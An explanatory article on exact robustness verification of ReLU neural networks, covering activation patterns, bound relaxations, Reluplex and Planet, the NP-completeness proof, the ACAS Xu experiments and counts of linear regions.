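# Exact verification of neural network robustness through activation patterns, and why its cost grows with depth and width

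## Activation patterns and the robustness question

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set. One such property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the label the network assigns. For example, a network that classifies a handwritten digit as an eight should still do so after each pixel is altered slightly. Many accurate networks are not robust. Attackers can compute adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network assign the wrong label.

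An attack can show that a network is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and an image of an eight, in which each pixel value could change by up to 0.1. The attack followed the network's gradient for 200 steps, with ten random restarts, and the network still labelled the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network labels as a two.

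An exact verifier carries out such a search systematically and, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Exact verifiers exist for networks whose neurons apply ReLU(t) = max(0, t), because such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces and the question is easy to answer on each piece. The verifiers can be very slow because the number of pieces can double with every neuron.

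### Robustness as a minimisation problem

A ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of hidden layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, then applies the ReLU to it. The output layer also computes weighted sums, but without a ReLU. It produces one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Depth is the number of hidden layers, width is the number of neurons in each, and input dimension is the number of input coordinates that may vary.

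A network is locally robust at an input, for a radius r, if it assigns the same label to every point within distance r of that input. Distance is measured in the maximum norm, so each coordinate can change by up to r independently of the others, and the neighbourhood is a box centred on the input (a square when there are two coordinates).

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and the network is robust exactly when the margin against every rival stays positive throughout the box. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines verification as an optimisation problem in which the verifier finds the smallest margin in the box and checks its sign. With ten labels there are nine margins. Subtracting one score from another is a weighted sum, so a verifier can include the subtraction in the last layer and treat each margin as the only output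 of a slightly altered network. Gowal and colleagues found that this also gives tighter bounds than computing bounds on the two scores separately and subtracting afterwards.

The field's annual competition poses its problems in the same form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical instance as a digit classifier, one image, a radius and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and none if it runs out of time or gives up. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

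That penalty reflects the demand that a verifier be sound, which means that it never declares a false property proved. Exactness, or completeness, is a further demand, and many useful methods give it up. An incomplete verifier computes some number that is certainly no larger than the smallest margin. If the number is positive, the network is robust. If it is negative, the network may be fragile or the number may merely be too low, and the verifier has to answer "unknown". (These definitions suppose exact real arithmetic. Computers round, and near a margin of zero the rounding can change the verdict.)

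### What a fixed pattern leaves over

A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its pre-activation is positive, and inactive otherwise. An input's activation pattern records which of the network's ReLU neurons are active and which are inactive. Inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They also warn against confusing activation regions with linear regions, the pieces of input space bounded by places where the network's slope changes abruptly. For example, many activation regions can merge into a single linear region if an entire layer is inactive.

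If the activation pattern is fixed in advance, the margin is a linear function of the input, up to a constant. Each pre-activation in the first hidden layer has this form. An active neuron outputs its pre-activation and an inactive neuron outputs zero, so the layer's outputs have this form too. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of those outputs, so the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the margin. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) writes each activation step as multiplication by a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one.

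The requirement that the neurons really do have this pattern is linear too. It costs one inequality per neuron, saying that the pre-activation is at least zero or at most zero. (Both versions may include zero itself, because a neuron with pre-activation zero outputs zero either way.) The box adds two inequalities per input coordinate. What remains is a linear program, the task of minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and it can end in three ways:

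- No input satisfies the inequalities. The pattern does not occur in the box, and the verifier discards it.
- The minimum is positive. The network is robust on this region.
- The minimum is zero or negative. The input that attains it is a counterexample.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, bases a verifier on this reduction and points out that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty is that there may be as many as 2^N of them, one for each activation pattern, because each of the N neurons has two possible states.

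Often most of these can be ruled out immediately, because a stable neuron is either active for all inputs in the box or inactive for all of them. Only unstable neurons, which are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, can add patterns, so a network with U unstable neurons has at most 2^U. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that each neuron a verifier can show to be stable halves this worst-case count. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) write in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

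The number of patterns is at most 2^U, and a verifier that can rule out many patterns at once will need far fewer than 2^U checks. Still, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

### A network with three neurons

A very small network shows all of this in numbers. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of three neurons, and its margin is

f = ReLU(x1 + 3) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.5.

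One can read the first neuron's output minus 1.5 as the score of the correct label, and the sum of the other two neurons' outputs as the score of the rival label. The box is centred at the origin, where f = 1.5, and contains all points with |x1| ≤ r and |x2| ≤ r.

The pre-activation of the first neuron ranges from 3 − r to 3 + r. For r below 3, that range is entirely positive, so the neuron is stable and its ReLU passes x1 + 3 through unchanged. The other two pre-activations range from −2r to 2r, so those neurons are unstable however small the box is. With only two unstable neurons, four activation patterns remain instead of eight.

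| Sign of x1 + x2 | Sign of x1 − x2 | Where in the box | Margin f |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | x1 is larger than \|x2\| | 1.5 − x1 |
| positive | negative | x2 is larger than \|x1\| | 1.5 − x2 |
| negative | positive | −x2 is larger than \|x1\| | 1.5 + x2 |
| negative | negative | −x1 is larger than \|x2\| | 1.5 + x1 |

The four formulas combine into one, f = 1.5 − max(|x1|, |x2|). The graph of the margin is a pyramid with its peak at the origin and one side above each of the four activation regions. Each of the four linear programs has the minimum 1.5 − r, so the network is robust exactly when r is below 1.5. At r = 1.6, the point (1.6, 0) is a counterexample. The neurons output 4.6, 1.6 and 1.6 there, which gives a margin of −0.1. A verifier that starts with the first pattern finds this point with one linear program. To prove robustness at r = 1.4 by enumeration, it has to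 solve all four, since any region could contain a counterexample.

Once r exceeds 3, the first neuron is also unstable, and the maximum number of patterns rises to eight, but only seven occur. The first neuron is inactive only where x1 is below −3, and the other two are active together only where x1 is positive, so the pattern with the first neuron inactive and the other two active has an empty region.

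### Two bounds that avoid the patterns

Solving four linear programs is easy, but solving 2^100 is infeasible, so verifiers first try to settle the question with a bound. Interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation, gives the simplest one. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses each incoming neuron's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative; the upper limit does the reverse. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both limits. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still lists it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

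In the example, for r below 3, the first neuron outputs at least 3 − r and the other two at most 2r each. Hence

f ≥ (3 − r) − 2r − 2r − 1.5 = 1.5 − 5r,

which is positive for r below 0.3. That is a fifth of the true radius. The loss comes from treating the neurons as if they had nothing to do with one another. The bound sets x1 to −r in the first neuron and to r in the other two, and it sets x2 to r in the second neuron and to −r in the third. No input does all of this at once.

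A better bound keeps the neurons tied to the input and gives up precision only at the ReLU. Consider an unstable neuron with pre-activation t, output z, and known limits l below zero and u above it. The possible pairs (t, z) lie on a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle that has these three points as corners:

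z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers used these inequalities in 2017, with l and u from interval arithmetic. Gokavarapu gives a short proof that the triangle is the convex hull of the bent line, so no smaller convex set contains the line. A tighter convex relaxation therefore needs better limits l and u or constraints that involve several neurons jointly. Because all three conditions are linear, a single linear program covers every pattern, and its minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin.

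For the second and third neurons of the example, l = −2r and u = 2r, and the upper side of the triangle becomes z ≤ t/2 + r. Adding the two neurons gives at most (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2r, which is x1 + 2r. The first neuron is stable and contributes x1 + 3 exactly. The x1 terms cancel, and

f ≥ (x1 + 3) − (x1 + 2r) − 1.5 = 1.5 − 2r.

This proves robustness for r below 0.75, which is two and a half times the radius that interval arithmetic certifies and half of the true radius. The remaining error arises at the origin, where the second and third neurons both output 0 but the triangles allow each of them to output r, and the linear program's solution uses those values. Real networks show a similar gap. Li and colleagues report that the triangle relaxation usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one.

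At r = 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. The triangle bound is −0.5 and the interval bound is −3.5. Because both are negative, a verifier that relies on either must return "unknown".

In deeper networks, loose limits also inflate the count of unstable neurons, because a verifier uses those limits to sort neurons into stable and unstable. Suppose the margin f fed a further ReLU neuron instead of being the output. At r = 1 its true range is from 0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −3.5 to 2.5, so the verifier would have to count the neuron as unstable and consider both cases. In practice, U therefore also includes stable neurons that the limits cannot prove stable. On digit classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5%. An improved version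 cut this to under 36.8%, and was off by less than 0.4% in the first two layers.

### Stability depends on the box

Whether each of the three neurons is stable depends on the input box. In a box of radius 0.3 centred at (0.8, 0), x1 lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.3 and 0.3. The first pre-activation ranges from 3.5 to 4.1, and the other two from 0.2 to 1.4. All three neurons are active everywhere in the box, so U = 0 and there is only one pattern. For this pattern f = 1.5 − x1, and one linear program is enough to find the smallest margin, which is 0.4. A box of the same size centred at the origin has two unstable neurons and four patterns.

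The linear program is hardly needed here. Every neuron is stable, so the region fills the whole box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus the radius times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Interval arithmetic carried through to the margin would have given a lower bound of 3.5 − 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.8, which does not prove robustness. But its bounds on the pre-activations were tight enough to fix the activation pattern, which made the exact calculation possible.

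Developers can exploit this dependence by training a network so that more of its neurons are stable around typical inputs. A verifier can also exploit it by shrinking the set of inputs it considers. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) observes that a neuron that is unstable on the whole set may be stable on a part of it. For example, the box around (0.8, 0) lies inside the larger box of radius 1.1 around the origin. On the larger box, two neurons are unstable and the triangle bound is −0.7, although the smallest margin is again 0.4.

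## 2010 to 2017: case splitting and the proof of NP-completeness

The first attempts to verify neural networks automatically used general-purpose solvers and could only handle very small networks. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella studied a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles, and proved that it only outputs positions in a safe region. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, according to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). Its neurons applied a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella replaced this function with a coarse approximation that a solver could handle, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. By 2012 they could verify networks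 with about 20 hidden neurons.

ReLU networks need no such approximation, but solvers stalled on them too. Most were SMT solvers, which combine a SAT solver (a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a logical formula) with a procedure for arithmetic. The SAT part fixes each neuron as active or inactive, and the arithmetic part checks the resulting linear program. In practice, the solvers had to try a great many of the 2^N activation patterns before reaching an answer.

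Two dedicated solvers appeared in 2017. Ehlers built Planet, which still uses a SAT solver to choose whether neurons are active or inactive, but adds the triangle relaxation. Before each new choice, Planet checks whether the relaxation has a solution with the neurons fixed so far. If not, Planet discards every pattern that contains those choices. It also looks for a small subset of the choices that already contradict each other, and excludes that combination for the rest of the search.

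Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a network that predicts collisions between vehicles. The SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi were too slow to be practical until Ehlers added the relaxation's inequalities to their input. Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most queries, which suggests that the relaxation mattered more than Planet's search. On a digit classifier, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a three by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a four. With changes of up to 12%, Planet timed out after four hours.

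### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off splitting for as long as possible. The solver, named for "ReLU with simplex", looks for a counterexample, such as an input in the box with a margin of zero or less. It stores each neuron's pre-activation p and output P as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that P = ReLU(p). Everything else is linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle it.

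The simplex method starts with every variable at zero, which may put some of them outside their limits. It moves one of these back within its limits, adjusts other variables so that the equations hold again, and continues with any variables that the adjustment has pushed out. If a variable is outside its limits and nothing in its equation has room to move the right way, the linear conditions contradict each other. Reluplex adds repairs and splits to this loop:

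1. While any variable is outside its limits, take simplex steps. If they end in a contradiction, this case contains no counterexample.
2. If all variables are within their limits but some pair violates P = ReLU(p), repair it by changing p to match P or P to match p. Then return to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split. Solve one copy of the problem with p ≥ 0 and another with p ≤ 0.
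4. If all the limits and all the ReLU rules hold, report the counterexample.

Katz and colleagues work through the method on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. The pre-activations are p = x and q = −x, the neurons output P = ReLU(p) and Q = ReLU(q), and the network outputs y = P + Q. They use the method to determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | Still wrong |
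|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and P with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P is not ReLU(p) |
| Repair p, and raise x with it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

Proving robustness takes more, because repairs cannot succeed when there is no counterexample. Consider again the three-neuron network with margin x1 + 1.5 − P − Q, where p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2, on the box of radius 1.4 around the origin. A counterexample would need P + Q ≥ x1 + 1.5. Suppose that the repairs keep failing and Reluplex splits on p:

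- If p ≥ 0, then P = x1 + x2, and the condition becomes Q ≥ 1.5 − x2. Since x2 is at most 1.4, Q is at least 0.1. The neuron is therefore active, so Q = x1 − x2, and the condition becomes x1 ≥ 1.5. No such point is in the box.
- If p ≤ 0, then P = 0, and the condition becomes Q ≥ x1 + 1.5, which is again at least 0.1. So Q = x1 − x2, and the condition becomes x2 ≤ −1.5, which is also outside the box.

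One split replaces the four linear programs that plain enumeration needs. Reluplex achieves this through bound tightening, which uses the equations to derive narrower limits for the variables. Tightening can settle a neuron without a split, as it did for the second neuron in both cases above. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for tightening to settle all the others.

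Tightening also exposes contradictions, where a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit. The cause is sometimes an earlier split. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three without trying their other halves.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than Planet. Planet, however, has no rule for choosing which neurons to split on first.

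In theory, Reluplex is exact. It repairs each pair only a limited number of times before splitting, and once it has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, only linear programs remain. The implementation, however, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding error. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots (the steps in which simplex rewrites its equations) and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

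### Why finding a counterexample is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. The problem here is to decide whether a given network has an input that, together with its output, meets given linear conditions.

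Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness together with Reluplex, but both halves of the proof had flaws. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired them.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate. A verifier runs the network on it and checks the conditions. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof didn't show that a polynomial number of digits is enough to write one down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Checking it takes one linear program, and any solution is an input that meets the conditions. Conversely, if such an input exists, its activation pattern passes the check. In an extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange add that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients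 always has a solution of polynomial size, so the original certificate also works.

**NP-hardness.** The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. The translation uses small pieces of network, known as gadgets:

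- Literals: each variable A becomes an input a, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a.
- Clauses: if s is the sum of a clause's three literals, the gadget computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU ensures that a clause with two or three true literals still counts only once.
- Conjunction: the network adds up the clause values. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when every clause is true.

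This works if all inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. If every input is 1/2, the literals of every clause add up to 1.5, so any formula would appear satisfied. The network therefore needs another gadget to force each input to 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. In fact every a between 0 and 1 passes; at a = 1/2, for example, both terms are 0. The gadget of Sälzer and Lange computes

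ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |a − 1/2| − 1/2 and is 0 only at a = 0 and a = 1.

They also show that the pieces fit into a single hidden layer with one output. With the signs arranged so that this output is a margin, it reads

f = (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − s)) + (sum over variables of 1/2 − |a − 1/2|).

Let the box contain all points whose coordinates are between 0 and 1, so that its centre has every coordinate at 1/2 and its radius is 1/2. At the centre, f is half the number of variables, so the network gives the correct label there. No term of f is negative in the box, so f is 0 only if every term is 0. That requires each input to be 0 or 1 and each clause to contain a true literal, so the inputs form a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives f = 0, which counts as a counterexample. The network is therefore robust on this box exactly when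 the formula has no satisfying assignment. The network has only two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a polynomial-time exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange illustrate their gadgets with the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The resulting network has four inputs and eleven ReLUs. Its clause terms simplify to ReLU(1 − a − b − c), ReLU(a + c − b − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d).

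| Input (a, b, c, d) | Clause terms | Sum of the 0-or-1 terms | Margin f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a counterexample to robustness, and it corresponds to the satisfying assignment in which only B and C are true.

### What the proof implies for trained networks

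Unless P = NP, every exact verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks, however it splits cases and tightens bounds. A counterexample is short and can be checked by running the network, but proving robustness corresponds to proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and no known method keeps all such proofs short.

The result does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify. In the construction above, the weights encode a logical puzzle, the box covers the full range of every input, and every neuron is unstable. A robustness query about a trained network usually concerns a much smaller box, on which many neurons may be stable. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, and the same argument works if the bound applies only to the unstable ReLUs.

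They nevertheless consider it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks that is always easy to verify. One reason is that verification remains hard even when all weights and constants come from a set of three values: one negative, one positive and zero. Some simple restrictions on networks therefore don't guarantee fast verification. But a class counts as hard if it contains any hard networks, however rare, so experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks are hard to verify.

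### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues ran such an experiment on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and its developers explored replacing it with 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

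As a first test, Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries on two of the networks to Reluplex and five existing solvers, with a four-hour limit. All eight queries had a solution. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast when it needed no case split and timed out whenever it needed one. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

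The main test consisted of ten properties that the aircraft system should have.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
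| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proof | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
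| Intruder near, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, previously "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proof | 5.5 hours |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. The counterexample in the eighth row was a real error. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

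These numbers are far below the worst case. The first property took about 1.5 million splits across all its networks, while a single network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns. In the single-network queries that finished, Reluplex nested at most 69 splits. Even so, a single proof could take two days on a network much smaller than those used for image recognition.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network. The table gives the time for each check in seconds. Those marked with an asterisk found a counterexample, and all the others ended in a proof of robustness.

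| Input | r = 0.01 | r = 0.025 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.075 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 609 | 24* | 239* | 135* |
| 2 | 5 | 57 | 285 | 1,167 | 5,880 |
| 3 | 1 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
| 4 | 7 | 656 | 1,168* | 977* | 2* |
| 5 | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

For the fifth input, a tenfold increase in the radius raised the proof time from six seconds to four hours. Every column uses the same network, so network size cannot explain the difference. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex tends to find fewer stable neurons on a larger set of inputs. They also tried to verify a global form of robustness, which compares the network's scores for any two nearby inputs. This requires two copies of the network and a much larger set of inputs, and Reluplex could verify it only for networks with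 a few dozen neurons.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Reluplex was a proof of concept built on a modified open-source linear programming solver. Its successor, Marabou, began in 2019 as a re-implementation from scratch with its own linear programming engine. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which documents how the tool has changed since then, the initial version had only limited support for reasoning about the network as a whole rather than its individual equations. Researchers have since used Marabou in a wide range of applications. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

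## 2014 to 2019: counting activation regions as depth and width grow

A verifier that visits one region at a time only has to check the activation patterns that occur, out of 2^N conceivable ones. Researchers first counted these regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent and to explain the success of deep networks. Their early results concern the largest count that any choice of weights can reach, while later results concern random or trained weights, for which the count is usually far smaller.

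### One hidden layer

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the input, so it equals zero on a hyperplane (a point in one dimension, a line in two, a plane in three). The neuron is active on one side of the hyperplane and inactive on the other. The activation regions of a network with one hidden layer are therefore the pieces into which its neurons' hyperplanes cut the input space.

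Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions for two inputs by adding one line at a time. If a new line crosses each of the m existing lines at a different point, the crossings divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions.

The same argument works in d dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, the old hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one region. If R(n, d) is the largest number of regions for n neurons and d inputs, then

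R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. Hyperplanes with randomly chosen weights almost always reach this maximum. For the three-neuron network with two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which is the number of patterns found earlier for large boxes.

| Inputs d | Regions with n = 100 neurons |
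|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

When the number of neurons n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the count is close to n^d/d!. For fixed d, it grows as a polynomial of degree d in the width. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^n patterns can occur.

### What depth can add

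In a deeper layer, a neuron can switch in several separate places, because earlier layers can send different inputs to the same values. The tent map shows how far this can go. It has one input and two neurons:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Only the first neuron is active between 0 and 1/2, where t rises from 0 to 1. Both neurons are active between 1/2 and 1, where t falls back to 0.

Feeding t(x) into a second copy of the map gives t(t(x)). The second copy adds only two neurons, since their weighted sums can include the factors 2 and −4. As x moves from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. The function t(t(x)) therefore has four pieces, with corners at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces.

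| Copies k | Neurons 2k | Pieces between 0 and 1 | Most pieces with one hidden layer of 2k neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 41 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the first neuron of each copy is active except at isolated points, and the second neurons take on all 2^k combinations of active and inactive. Apart from those points, the network has k unstable neurons and reaches the maximum of 2^k activation patterns.

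Other networks can produce more linear pieces than the tent map with the same number of neurons. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) proves that with one input and at least three neurons per layer, the maximum number of pieces is exactly the product of (width + 1) over all layers. Five layers of four neurons can therefore have 5^5 = 3,125 pieces, about three times as many as the tent map gets from the same 20 neurons.

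Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to several inputs and describe it as folding. A layer that computes |x1| and |x2| folds the plane along both axes, so that all four quadrants land on one. Any cut that a later layer makes in that quadrant then appears in all four. In their construction, each layer of width n devotes n/d neurons (rounded down) to each of the d inputs and folds that coordinate into as many strips. The last layer cuts the folded space with ordinary hyperplanes. With L layers of equal width n, where n is at least d, some choice of weights therefore gives at least

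⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × R(n, d)

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. As *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) points out, this grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Inside each region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's neurons act like hyperplanes. A layer of width n can therefore cut each existing region into at most R(n, d) pieces, so L layers produce at most R(n, d)^L regions. For fixed depth and input dimension, this upper bound is of the order n^(dL), a growth rate that Maithra Raghu and colleagues derived in 2017.

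Serra and colleagues tighten the bound by taking account of inactive neurons. If only j neurons of a layer are active in some region, the layer's output varies in at most j dimensions there, and later layers can cut the region only as hyperplanes in j dimensions would. If the whole layer is inactive, no later layer can cut the region at all. Their bound is the sum of the products

C(n1, j1) × C(n2, j2) × … × C(nL, jL),

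where n1 to nL are the widths. The sum runs over all whole numbers j1 to jL from zero upwards such that each is at most d, at most the width of its own layer, and at most n − j for every earlier layer. They also improve the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues by replacing ⌊n/d⌋ with ⌊n/d⌋ + 1, provided that the width is at least 3d.

For two inputs and 30 neurons, the formulas give these values:

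| Network | Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 30 | exact maximum | 466 |
| Three layers of 10 | lower bound on the maximum, Montúfar and colleagues | 35,000 |
| Three layers of 10 | lower bound on the maximum, Serra and colleagues | 72,576 |
| Three layers of 10 | upper bound, Serra and colleagues | 175,616 |
| Any | number of conceivable patterns, 2^30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons arranged in two or more layers of equal width. For example, with two inputs, the lines of two neurons in the same layer can cross and form four regions. If the second neuron instead comes after the first, it receives a constant zero wherever the first is inactive, so it can only split the other half, and there are at most three regions. With 22 neurons and at least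 as many inputs, one layer can have all 4,194,304 possible regions, whereas two layers of 11 have at most 2,449,868. The ratio of the multilayer network's maximum to the single layer's tends to zero as the number of layers grows.

The regions of a deep image classifier can still be hard to enumerate. Serra and colleagues also show that a deep network with N neurons can have on the order of 2^(2N/3) regions once the input dimension is at least a third of the width.

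### Counting the regions of trained networks

These bounds depend only on a network's shape, so training does not change them. To count the activation patterns in trained networks, Serra and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two hidden layers. They then used a mixed-integer solver to list every activation pattern that occurs when each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1.

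A narrow first layer reduced the number of regions more than a narrow second layer did, and the upper bound showed much the same pattern. The median time for exact counting in networks with 19 neurons in the first layer and 3 in the second was about 450,000 times the median for networks with 1 and 21.

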